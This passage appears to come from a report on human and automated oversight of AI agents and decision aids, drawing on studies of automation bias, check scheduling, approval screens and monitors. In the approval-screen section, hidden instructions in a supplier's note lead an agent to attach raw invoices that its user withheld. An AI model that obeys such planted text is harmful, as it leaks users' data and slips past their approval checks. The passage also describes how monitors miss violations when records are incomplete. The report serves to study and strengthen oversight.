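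All four versions showed a table of nearby airports with their weather, runways and distance. One had no AI support. Another recommended airports once an emergency began. A third gave continuous support by highlighting possible problems at each airport from the start of the flight, but never recommended one. The fourth combined continuous support with recommendations in an emergency.

In the scenario designed to mislead the pilots, a power cut closed Hamburg airport and the tool favoured nearby Hanover. The tool didn't take traffic into account, though many other flights would also be heading for Hanover. Six of the eight pilots given only recommendations chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with three of the eight given the combined version, four given only continuous support and one with no AI. The researchers had told all the pilots that the AI ignored anything missing from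 the table.

Recommendations therefore made pilots less likely to think of traffic than the plain table did. The protective effect of earlier support is much less certain, since the difference between six pilots and three could easily be chance. Continuous support introduced its own bias by marking slightly wet runways in red at some alternative airports. Some pilots considered these runways safe but still found the red hard to ignore.

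In one of the other scenarios, an engine failure, pilots with any of the AI versions decided between 85 and 119 seconds sooner on average than those with the plain table. In a medical emergency, pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, though the statistical evidence for this is weak. Many of them had already picked an airport in case something urgent happened, so they only needed the recommendation to confirm their plan.

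That benefit depended on the pilots having prepared for the problem that occurred. When Hamburg closed, their plans for an urgent landing helped little, and decision times hardly differed between the versions.

An ordering system could apply the same idea by showing the manager local events, late deliveries and empty shelves during the day, before it proposes an order. It could also hide its proposal until the manager has entered a figure. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which delaying a recommendation like this reduced overreliance, but users disliked the delay. Requiring managers to enter a figure first for 50 orders a day would defeat much of the software's purpose, so it makes more sense for a few large or unusual orders.

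### Asking at better moments

An AI agent that asks for approval at every step wears people out, while one that asks only at the end may have built ten steps on an early mistake. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the choice between these as a scheduling problem. If the user has confirmed everything up to step i, the expected time to finish with the next check at step j is, in simplified form,

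T(i, j) = c + P(no error) × B(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [F(m) + R(m, j) + B(m − 1)]

Here c is the time a check takes, and B is the shortest expected time to finish from a given step. F(m) is the time to find an error at step m, and R(m, j) is the time to redo steps m to j. The sum covers every step where the first error could be. The software works backwards from the end of the task to find the checks that minimise the total.

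Suppose a task has ten steps of 20 seconds each. If step 2 goes wrong and the user checks only at the end, the agent must redo nine steps, which takes 180 seconds. With a check after step 5, the agent would redo only four steps, saving 100 seconds minus the time for the extra check. If step 9 goes wrong instead, the check after step 5 finds nothing and only adds time.

This pattern appeared when 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, scheduled checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine of the participants preferred the scheduled checks.

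However, the model minimises time and assumes that a user who checks a wrong result will recognise that it is wrong. In the researchers' preliminary study, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed most silent defects. A user who misses an error during a check confirms everything up to that point and may never return to it.

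The model also measures every mistake in lost time, so a wrong shopping item and a deleted customer database differ only in how long the work takes to redo. As agents become more accurate, the model schedules fewer checks. This is sensible for shopping, but Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

### Showing what an approval will do

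Better timing doesn't help if the approval request leaves out what the person needs to know. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, but hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead it to attach the raw invoices. The approval request shows only an approved recipient and an ordinary file name.

The researchers gave each of 80 volunteers one of four approval screens and asked them to judge 12 requests, half of them harmful. The first and simplest screen briefly described the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but connected them to state the consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

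| Approval screen | Harmful requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People with the fuller screens also rejected more good requests, but this doesn't explain the whole improvement. They were better at telling harmful requests from good ones, with sensitivity (d′) rising from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the consequence stated.

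Most of the improvement came from providing the missing facts. Stating the consequence reduced harmful approvals by an estimated further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this gain is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Stating the consequence made no difference where the harm depended on a chain of several steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen.

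The volunteers also saw a harmful request half the time, so they would probably approve a larger share at work, where nearly all requests are fine.

The fuller screen takes twice as long to read as the short description. For 300 requests, reading would take nearly three hours instead of about 80 minutes, and few people would keep going. Stating consequences is therefore most practical when the agent asks rarely, perhaps only before it sends, deletes or buys something.

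### When to stop relying on a person

If the manager who caught 5 of 20 planted errors were the last safeguard against orders that could bankrupt the shop, more than half of those orders would get through even at a true detection rate of 47%, the top of the interval. If several managers checked each order and missed errors independently, catching 99% would take eight managers at that rate, or about 16 at the observed 25%. Real colleagues tend to miss the same errors, as the simulated flight crews did, so the shop would need even more.

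A hard limit is better than a human check when someone can state the danger in advance. Software that blocks any order above 200 cases will stop an order for 480 every time, however tired the manager is. It won't stop an order for 60 that should have been 48, and it will sometimes block a large order that the shop needs for a festival. The manager can review the few orders it blocks, which are more worth checking because they are more likely to be wrong.

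Making an action reversible reduces the harm from a missed error, but not the chance of missing it. A company could hold an agent's emails for ten minutes, keep deleted files for a month, or try a new price in one shop first. If a company can undo a $500 error for $10, the manager's $2 check pays off only when more than a quarter of orders are wrong, so approving every action is probably a waste of time. But someone still has to notice the error before it's too late to undo it.

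Automatic checks don't get tired, and they can be much more thorough than people. The researchers who tested the approval screens also built a monitor that traced where each file came from and compared the agent's next action with the user's instructions. It blocked actions that broke the instructions or that it had too little information to judge. The monitor reduced the number of simulated attacks in which one agent carried out harmful actions from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the number of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120. Results were similar for a second agent.

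When some of the records were missing, the monitor caught 64% of violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%, and only 77% of ordinary tasks finished. A factory with old machines and incomplete logs might get results closer to these.

Adding a person to an automatic check helps most when the two can fail independently. Suppose a monitor catches 890 of 1,000 harmful actions and a person independently catches 76% of the remaining 110. About 26 get through. But if the person relies on a screen produced by the same monitor, the violations it missed won't appear there, and all 110 may get through. The person needs another source of information, such as a phone call to the supplier or a look at the shelf.

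Later audits can catch slow drift, but they come too late to save a batch of chemicals. To prevent that loss, a plant needs limits that act before the batch is ruined and a person who can stop the process when something happens that the limits don't cover.

People remain most useful where they have information the software lacks, as the car-parts buyers probably did about new products. Moving routine checks to software can give people more time for such cases, unless their employer just assigns them more screens to watch.

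### Can an employer show that oversight works without measuring detection?

An employer can document that it has appointed a supervisor, taught that person about automation bias and provided a button to stop the system. These records show that someone is in a position to oversee the software, but not how many errors that person catches. In Skitka's study, crews who were taught about automation bias still missed as many unannounced events as crews who weren't.

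If a rule requires only procedures, an employer may therefore be able to comply without measuring whether people catch errors. A claim that people reliably catch the system's errors needs evidence about those errors, including the ones people approved. An employer can get this evidence by deliberately inserting errors where that is safe. For a plant, it is better to do this in a simulator, although people may behave differently there. Where mistakes become obvious later, an employer can count how many of them someone had approved.

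Employers also need to check that test results are collected. GAO (2016), the US Congress's audit agency, found that some airports had not sent their planted-threat results to the national database, although the Transportation Security Administration required it. The causes were incompatible software and a lack of automatic uploading, and the missing results limited how the administration could use the data. An employer that plants errors without collecting the results may make its staff more alert, but it won't know how many errors they miss.
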